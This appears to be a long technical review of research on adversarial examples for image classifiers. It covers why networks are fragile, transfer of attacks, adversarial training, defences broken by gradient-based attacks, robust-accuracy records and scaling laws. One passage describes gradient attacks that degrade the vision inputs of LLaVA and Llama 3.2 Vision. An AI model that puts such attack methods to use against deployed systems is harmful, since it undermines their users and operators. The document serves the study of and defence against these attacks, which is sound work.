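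Part of their reply is weaker. They argued that if standard attacks merely leaked a little information about the target class, a new network would still rely mainly on the shapes, but their network relied more on the faint patterns. When Nakkiran reran the experiment with a standard ℓ∞ attack, the new network relied more on the shapes, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Whether a network relies more on shapes or faint patterns therefore depends on the attack and its budget.

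Nakkiran's result also has a gap, because the second term in his loss favours perturbations that make the other ten networks more certain of the true label, and these may add faint patterns of the true class. In the new training set, such patterns would indicate the same class as the shapes and push the network further towards the shifted labels. The low scores therefore show that his perturbations carry no usable information about the target class, but they do not rule out other predictive patterns. His result still shows that f is steep in directions that other networks trained on the same images ignore.

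### Fragility without faint patterns in the data

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data contain no vulnerable direction. Every image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A rule that checks whether an image is mostly white withstands a change of almost 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's classification of almost every test image.

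The network was robust after one pass through the training set. It became fragile later, when it had to give different labels to images that differed only in noise, which requires a steep function. Engstrom and colleagues accept the example and point out that networks trained on these images stay robust without label noise or overfitting. The example proves that fragility can come from the network itself, but it required a tenth of the labels to be wrong.

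Nakkiran also argues that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. Adding a term that is zero on all natural images but changes steeply away from them turns any robust feature into a non-robust one with the same values on those images. Every dataset would then have non-robust features, and whether a network used them would depend on the network.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows a similar combination of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. They answer that the relabelled-image experiment rules it out as an explanation of their result. An attack would flip only the useless part, so the useful part would be paired with the wrong label. A network trained on such images would do badly on ordinary ones, but theirs did well.

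### Leaks and distillation

Another objection is that the new network may have learned from visible patterns, because an attack can create a slight correlation between a robust feature and a random target label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much this could contribute. He took a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness to ℓ2 changes of 0.25 he could calculate exactly, and trained a second linear classifier on only its ten class scores.

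Trained on the randomly relabelled images, this classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10%. Ilyas and colleagues' network had scored 63.3% on the same task, so robust features could account for a substantial part of its success. Goh regards 23.5% as a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might leak more. Under the fixed rule, his classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so he found no leak and considers that version sound. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule to prevent this leak.

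Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an 8. A new network trained on the clothing and these labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly.

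Wallace reads the relabelled-image experiment as a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The researchers who ran the experiment agree, but add that their result also holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network copies features rather than weights. It could not do well on new photographs if these features were useless.

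Both sides describe the same process but disagree about what passes from one network to the other. In Wallace's experiments, visible patterns can carry the information. For example, his first network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because many frogs appear on green backgrounds, and the new network then learns that green suggests "frog". Under the fixed rule, the perturbation has to carry the information.

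### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under any training method, not just when a network learns to predict labels. Using the same rebuilding method as Ilyas and colleagues, they made one set of CIFAR-10 images that keeps only the features of a standard network and another that keeps only those of a robust one. They then trained separate networks on each set to predict labels, match two altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after the same kind of training on the original images.

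This ratio was at least 0.791 under all four methods for images rebuilt from the robust network. For images rebuilt from the standard network, it was 0.433 when the network learned to match altered copies, and 0.307 under the worst of the four methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

The low ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. An image rebuilt from a standard network mostly resembles the unrelated photograph from which the search started, and only faint patterns match its label. Nothing in a method that doesn't use labels would make it favor those patterns over the visible content. The test shows that the patterns are not prominent, but faint patterns can still predict the label.

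The transfer results are harder to explain from the data alone. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. All these networks were trained on the same photographs, so the training objective must affect which weaknesses they share.

Li and colleagues also retested the claim that images rebuilt from a robust network produce robust classifiers, using AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.9%, close to the 21.9% Ilyas and colleagues reported. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the worst of the four training methods gave only 0.23%. The ℓ∞ budget is more demanding because it allows changes with ℓ2 lengths of up to 0.87, but the result still suggests that cleaning the data is not enough to make a classifier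 robust.

Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for such findings in 2019, when they wrote that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features behind adversarial examples.

### How a perturbation can encode the training data

It may seem odd that faint noise can teach a network to recognise objects. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how this happens in a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assume that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another. Long training then gives the network a flat decision boundary, and the direction perpendicular to it is

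u = Σₖ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σₖ λₖyₖxₖ‖,

a sum of all the training images xₖ, with a plus or minus sign according to the label yₖ and positive weights λₖ of similar size. An attack that pushes an image towards a target label y′ adds the perturbation εy′u. It looks like noise because it mixes so many images, yet it contains every image in the training set.

Now consider what a new network learns from the altered image x + εy′u with the label y′. Its own boundary is again a weighted sum of images multiplied by their labels, and each one contributes

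y′(x + εy′u) = y′x + εu,

since y′ times y′ is 1. If the target labels are random, the terms y′x have random signs and largely cancel. The term εu is the same every time, so it accumulates. Over N images the random terms grow roughly as √N and the shared term as N, and the new network ends up with nearly the same boundary as the old one. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few particular training images. There the wrong labels can win.

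The result also holds when the attack changes only a few pixels or adds the perturbations to random noise. In the noise case, a network can learn to classify natural images without having seen any.

The condition on the data excludes real photograph collections. For images of equal length, the cosine between any two must be below 1/(3N), which is 1/150,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. So many images cannot all be that close to perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop this condition and allow any data, but they require a very wide network whose weights barely move during training. The perturbation of image xₙ then points along

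(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ,

where T is the training time and, for a ReLU network, Φ is the probability that a random hidden unit is active at both images. The remainder ξₙ includes what is left of the random starting weights. Its length stays roughly constant, while the sum can grow with training time and image size.

The new network's answer provably matches the old one's wherever two simplified scores have the same sign and are both large enough. The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the input dimension, which for CIFAR-10 means more than nine million hidden units. In the group's experiments on artificial data, however, about 100 were enough.

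The formula includes both proposed causes, the data and the network. The sum comes from the data, and two networks trained on the same images share it. The remainder is specific to one network, much like the random part of the gradient in Nakkiran's account.

The theorem also limits what the relabelled-image experiment can prove. It holds for any training set, even one with random labels, so a perturbation can carry the training data whether or not those data contain patterns that help with new images. In a small example, Wallace assigned random labels to 32 points in a plane, trained a network on them and made adversarial examples for it. A new network trained only on these examples gave 23 of the 32 original points their assigned labels. The perturbations had passed on what the first network had learned, although there was no general pattern to learn. Kumano and colleagues also do not ask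 whether the features in a perturbation are robust.

### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a network on most images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) attributes such perturbations to similarities in the decision boundary near different images.

Suppose the boundary near each image is flat and one unit away, and the shortest directions to it all lie in a space of m dimensions. Then, for most images, either adding or subtracting a single perturbation with a length of order √m crosses the boundary. Random noise would need a length of order √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is nine. In deep networks, the directions spread over many more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model predicts larger perturbations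 than researchers find.

Curvature closes the gap. If the boundary bends towards the images, a sideways step crosses it sooner. The group proved that if the boundary bends this way by at least κ in most directions of a shared m-dimensional space, a universal perturbation exists with a length of about

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ.

To test this, they took a small convolutional network, LeNet, and found the directions in which its decision boundary curved most on average near 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They then drew random perturbations from the space of these directions, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. These perturbations changed the network's label for nearly 85% of new images. An earlier search method achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Perturbations drawn this way are nearly perpendicular to one another, which explains why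 retraining a network on some of them does little to protect it against the rest.

Different networks share some of their vulnerable directions. The most strongly curved directions of LeNet overlapped with those of another CIFAR-10 network far more than random directions would. On ImageNet, directions computed from CaffeNet were also mostly curved towards the images in VGG-16, a deeper network. So not every vulnerable direction is an accident of one image or one training run. But these results don't show whether the data or the architecture is responsible, because the compared networks were all convolutional and each pair was trained on the same images.

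### When weaknesses transfer

If faint patterns in the data were the whole cause, networks trained on the same data should share weaknesses whatever their design. Nakkiran's standard attacks pushed a second network to the same wrong class in 52.1% or 82.5% of cases, far more than chance, but both networks were ResNet-18s. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared different architectures and found that ordinary classifiers had almost no similarity in how they responded to attacks, and that attacks transferred only weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers responded in consistently similar ways, and even a simple attack transferred well between them.

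*Defense That Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks work against many kinds of target network. The paper's explanation is that they disrupt the visible parts of objects, which most networks rely on. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with less disruption to those parts by exploiting cues more specific to that network.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the view that adversarial examples come from the data. The patterns networks share most reliably seem to be the visible ones, and an ordinary network adds many sensitivities of its own. But transfer rates also depend on the attack and on how much it may change the image, so weak transfer of one attack does not prove that two networks share few weaknesses.

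*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies detectors that tell real pictures from fabricated ones. One attack transferred best between detectors built on the same underlying network, while another attack's transfer depended more on shared pretraining and training data. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks that alter the input generally transfer, whereas the transfer of attacks that alter a network's internal activations depends on how similarly the two networks arrange those activations.

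### Which predictions survive

Leftover random weights cannot be the main cause of the adversarial examples that standard attacks find. Other networks assign those examples to the same wrong class, and a new network trained on them learns about that class. One network's leftover weights could not produce either effect. The data cannot be the only cause either, because Nakkiran's perturbations fool only the network they were made for, and the training method affects which examples transfer to other networks.

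The remaining explanations all allow for both learning and transfer, so the relabelled-image experiment does not distinguish between them. Kumano and colleagues, for example, derive the result from the way gradient descent builds weights out of training images, without assuming any faint patterns.

The experiment is somewhat hard to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from perturbations because they combine features that are useful in themselves. But the more an attack gains from overlap, the less of the perturbation consists of the target's own features. In the earlier example with 400 overlapping features, overlap made the attack √2 times as effective, and half of the perturbation's squared length lay along the target feature. If overlap in one layer made the attack a hundred times as effective, that share would be one part in 10,000. A new network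 could then learn little about the target class, unless it developed the same pattern of overlaps or the other features also helped to identify that class.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need images whose predictive patterns they know. They could generate pictures in which visible shapes determine the label, make two copies of this training set, and add a faint pattern that also predicts the label to only one copy. They would then use each copy to train networks that differ in feature overlap but are equally accurate, and measure how far the images lie from the decision boundary. If faint patterns are the cause, the networks trained without them should be robust at every level of overlap. If superposition is the cause, fragility should rise with overlap in both copies. If the training bias or leftover weights are responsible, networks should remain fragile even without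 the pattern and with little overlap. Changing the starting weights would help distinguish between these two causes. If the geometric view is right, the distances should not differ between networks, because the error rates are the same.

Without a way to control superposition in real networks, researchers can run only the half of the experiment that varies the data. Training networks on the black and white images without label noise is a very small version of that half, and those networks stayed robust. But telling black from white takes only one feature, so the networks had nothing to superpose.

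## Whether more data, larger networks and robust training remove the problem

Researchers can train more robust networks without settling why networks are fragile. The main method is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated as minimising the loss under the most damaging perturbation of each training image.

### One step of adversarial training

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255. In each training step, the program takes a batch of images and attacks each one with seven steps of projected gradient descent, of 2/255 each. The weights stay fixed during the attack. Next, the program holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights once,

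θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x, y),

where θ stands for the weights, η is the step size, and L is the loss on an altered image x with the correct label y. Since the weights have changed, it has to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

This update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it changes with the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this is harmless if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around several images. The searches ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, so other gradient attacks are unlikely to find much worse ones, although isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist.

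Robust training requires a strong enough attack and a large enough network. Networks trained on one-step adversarial examples with a large perturbation budget learned to resist only those examples and had no robustness to attacks that take repeated steps. Small networks trained against the stronger, repeated-step attack gave every image the same label.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in forward passes. One forward pass is the computation needed to classify an image once. A training step with a ten-step attack takes about 27 forward passes per image, compared with about 3 for an ordinary step.

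### Defences that hid the gradient

Many early defences seemed to work only because researchers tested them with attacks that got stuck. For example, multiplying all of a fragile network's scores by 100 leaves every image's label, and therefore the decision boundary, unchanged. But a margin of 10 becomes 1,000, and the softmax gives the other classes probabilities of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds these probabilities and the gradient of the loss to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot change the image.

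Defensive distillation, proposed in 2015, had much the same effect. Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016 with an attack based on the difference between two scores, which still has a useful gradient.

Other defences rounded the pixel values before classification, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Others altered the image at random, which makes the gradient noisy, but an attacker can average it over many random alterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

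RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack, which includes a random search that needs no gradient. The ranking also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network.

Adversarial training against multi-step attacks has held up better. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, whereas the stronger attacks reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero. The measurements by Paiton and colleagues also show that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images.

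### Robust accuracy since 2017

The table shows how robust accuracy has changed. The 2017 figure comes from the twenty-step attack and the others from AutoAttack. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Year | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | Wide ResNet | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
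| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 2022 | Swin-B | 75.05% | 47.42% |
| ImageNet | 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the WideResNet-94-16, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports the Swin-B figures. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a way to modify a network after training by suppressing small deviations of its activations from their average. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the two MeanSparse networks as the most robust on RobustBench and notes that the ranking's newest entry dates from 2024.

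For ImageNet, the best published result is higher than the best on the ranking. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on 5,000 test photographs, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. Its largest network had one billion parameters, compared with about 200 million in the largest earlier adversarially trained networks. It also learned from more than a billion captioned pictures, while earlier work had typically used about a million photographs. To reduce the computation, the group did most of the training on images of 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, followed by a short period at full size with three steps. Robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations, which the training had not included, was 14.2 points above the previous best for such networks. The network, data and training schedule changed together, so the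 result does not show how much each contributed.

These are large improvements, but a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images still get a wrong label, either before or after an attack. The reported accuracies are upper bounds, and the accuracy that certified methods can guarantee is far lower.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with published results for ordinary networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network was 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one, and the most robust ImageNet network on the ranking was 12.2 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These comparisons are approximate because the published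 networks were trained differently. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* made a more direct comparison by training three networks with and without adversarial training, which lowered their accuracy by about 10 points.

The example by Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable coordinate and thousands of weak ones, shows how such a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. The reliable coordinate and the average of the weak ones disagree on about 5% of ordinary inputs, where an accurate classifier has to follow the weak coordinates. After an attack, the two disagree on about 95% of inputs, and following the weak coordinates gives the wrong label.

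The classifier cannot distinguish an attacked input from an ordinary one on which the coordinates disagree. If it follows the first coordinate in a fraction q of disagreements, it misclassifies about 0.05q of ordinary inputs and correctly classifies about 0.95q of attacked ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy in this example is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

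Photographs probably do not require such a severe trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. People recognise them accurately despite most small perturbations, and Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes within twice the usual perturbation budget of each other. Both kinds of accuracy have also risen as training data has grown. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network only on computer-generated images, 300 million of them, and it reached 93.27% ordinary and 71.7% robust accuracy, both far above the 2017 figures. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of the robust networks in Bunzel's survey rose from 62.6% for 2019 to 77.4% for 2024. Networks and training methods improved over the same period, so more data does not account for all of these gains. The gap between robust and ordinary training has narrowed but not closed.

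### How much data robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, the inputs come from two Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

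The simplest classifier uses a single labelled example, multiplied by its label, as its weight vector w. On a new input, the part of the score that comes from the class is about d, and the random part is typically about σ²√d, which is proportional to d when σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4). If that multiple is small enough, the class part is much larger than the random part, and one example is enough for 99% accuracy.

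An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. The entries of w are mostly noise of size σ, so this drop is roughly εσd, which grows as εd^(5/4). For a fixed ε and large enough d, it exceeds the class part of the score. Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n and the drop in score by about the same factor, so the classifier needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer examples than this, up to a logarithmic factor, the robust accuracy of any learning method is hardly better than guessing. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but the constants are too uncertain to estimate how many photographs are needed.

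The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each coordinate to the nearer value. This undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit the idea that robust training needs more images. RobustBench lists 59.53% robust accuracy for a 2019 network that Carmon and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled photographs. Later record-setting networks were trained with millions of generated images. The generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so part of the benefit may come from covering the space between the original photographs rather than from new information about the classes.

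### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, make a similar argument about the size of the network. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d coordinates each, and its error is lower than the noise in the labels would allow if it had learned only the true pattern. It must then have memorised some of the noise. They prove that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

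√(nd / p),

if inputs have a length of about 1. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how much of the noise the network has fitted.

The proof uses concentration of measure. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it can hardly fit random labels. The chance that one such function, chosen in advance, fits the noise to a given degree is at most about e^(−nd/L²), up to constants. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the noise, p has to be at least of order nd/L². Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so the network would need about 150 million parameters.

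The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with strong concentration, or a mixture of several such distributions. It also assumes that the labels contain real noise, that the parameters are not extremely large, and that small changes in the parameters cause only limited changes in the output. The first assumption is doubtful for photographs, since 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If 98 were the relevant dimension, the estimate would fall to about 5 million parameters.

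The law also gives only a necessary condition. A network with more than 150 million parameters can fit the data smoothly, but training may still produce a steep one. The previous CIFAR-10 record belonged to an adversarially trained network with 267 million parameters, and attacks still succeeded on many images. The law also does not limit a network that doesn't fit the noise. Bartoldson and colleagues used most generated images only once or twice in training, so their networks had little opportunity to memorise individual labels. The law best describes cases like Nakkiran's black and white images, where a robust network became fragile as it learned the wrong labels.

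### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far larger networks and more data can go when training includes attacks. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on ordinary and attacked test images. For generated images indistinguishable in quality from real ones, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. Lower image quality raises E. The formula also predicted results for image generators not used to fit it.

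The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays at 0.48. The group's conversion from loss to accuracy puts the resulting ceiling at about 90% robust accuracy. The formula predicts about 71% for a network with 316 million parameters trained on 100 million images from the best generator. Ten times as many parameters and images would take roughly a hundred times the computation and raise the predicted accuracy only to about 76%.

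The formula helped the group choose better combinations of network size and data. A network with 79 million parameters used the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder and beat it, though the older network was more than three times as large. But the group estimates that reaching human performance by scaling up current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their best network needed.

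The ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond the measurements. A different formula fitted to the same experiments gave E = 0.52, or a ceiling of about 87%. Better training methods could also change the constants. For instance, MeanSparse added 1.6 points to the same network without more training data.

To find out whether the ceiling reflects a problem with the test images, three members of the group labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They labelled about 64% correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than for the same images without perturbations. If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The group judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer matched what people saw. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different class, such as a horse that now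 looked like a dog.

This result qualifies the earlier finding that people with enough time are rarely fooled. Those experiments used larger photographs and perturbations computed on ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 8/255 is apparently enough to change the true label in some cases. This may also happen to a few training images, since the group shows a horse that the training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. A network trained to keep the label "horse" for such images would learn the wrong answer.

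The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Invalid images do not explain why the network does worse than people. Excluding these images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

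### Large networks trained without attacks

Most large image networks are trained without adversarial examples. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered photographs visibly, for example by laying geometric patterns over them, and measured how often a correct label became wrong. This rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in network size. The two effects overlap because the larger networks also tended to have more training data. DINOv2, trained without labels on a carefully selected collection of images, had the lowest rate at 10.3%, slightly below the rates of networks trained on about 155 times as many images.

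Scale therefore helps against visible changes, but none of these tests involved a search for the worst small perturbation. Direct attacks on large networks still succeed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used projected gradient descent to alter the images given to LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that take images and text. LLaVA's accuracy fell by up to 36.0 percentage points. Llama 3.2 Vision's fell by about 10 points and then hardly changed as the allowed perturbation grew. The paper tentatively attributes this smaller drop to Llama 3.2 Vision's design and larger training set. The plateau could also mean that the attack failed to find stronger perturbations, as happens with attacks on networks with hidden gradients.

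CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images, but in the measurements by Salvatore and colleagues it resembled a small standard classifier. These results provide no evidence that scale alone removes adversarial examples. The large gains in robustness to small worst-case perturbations have come from training networks on such perturbations.
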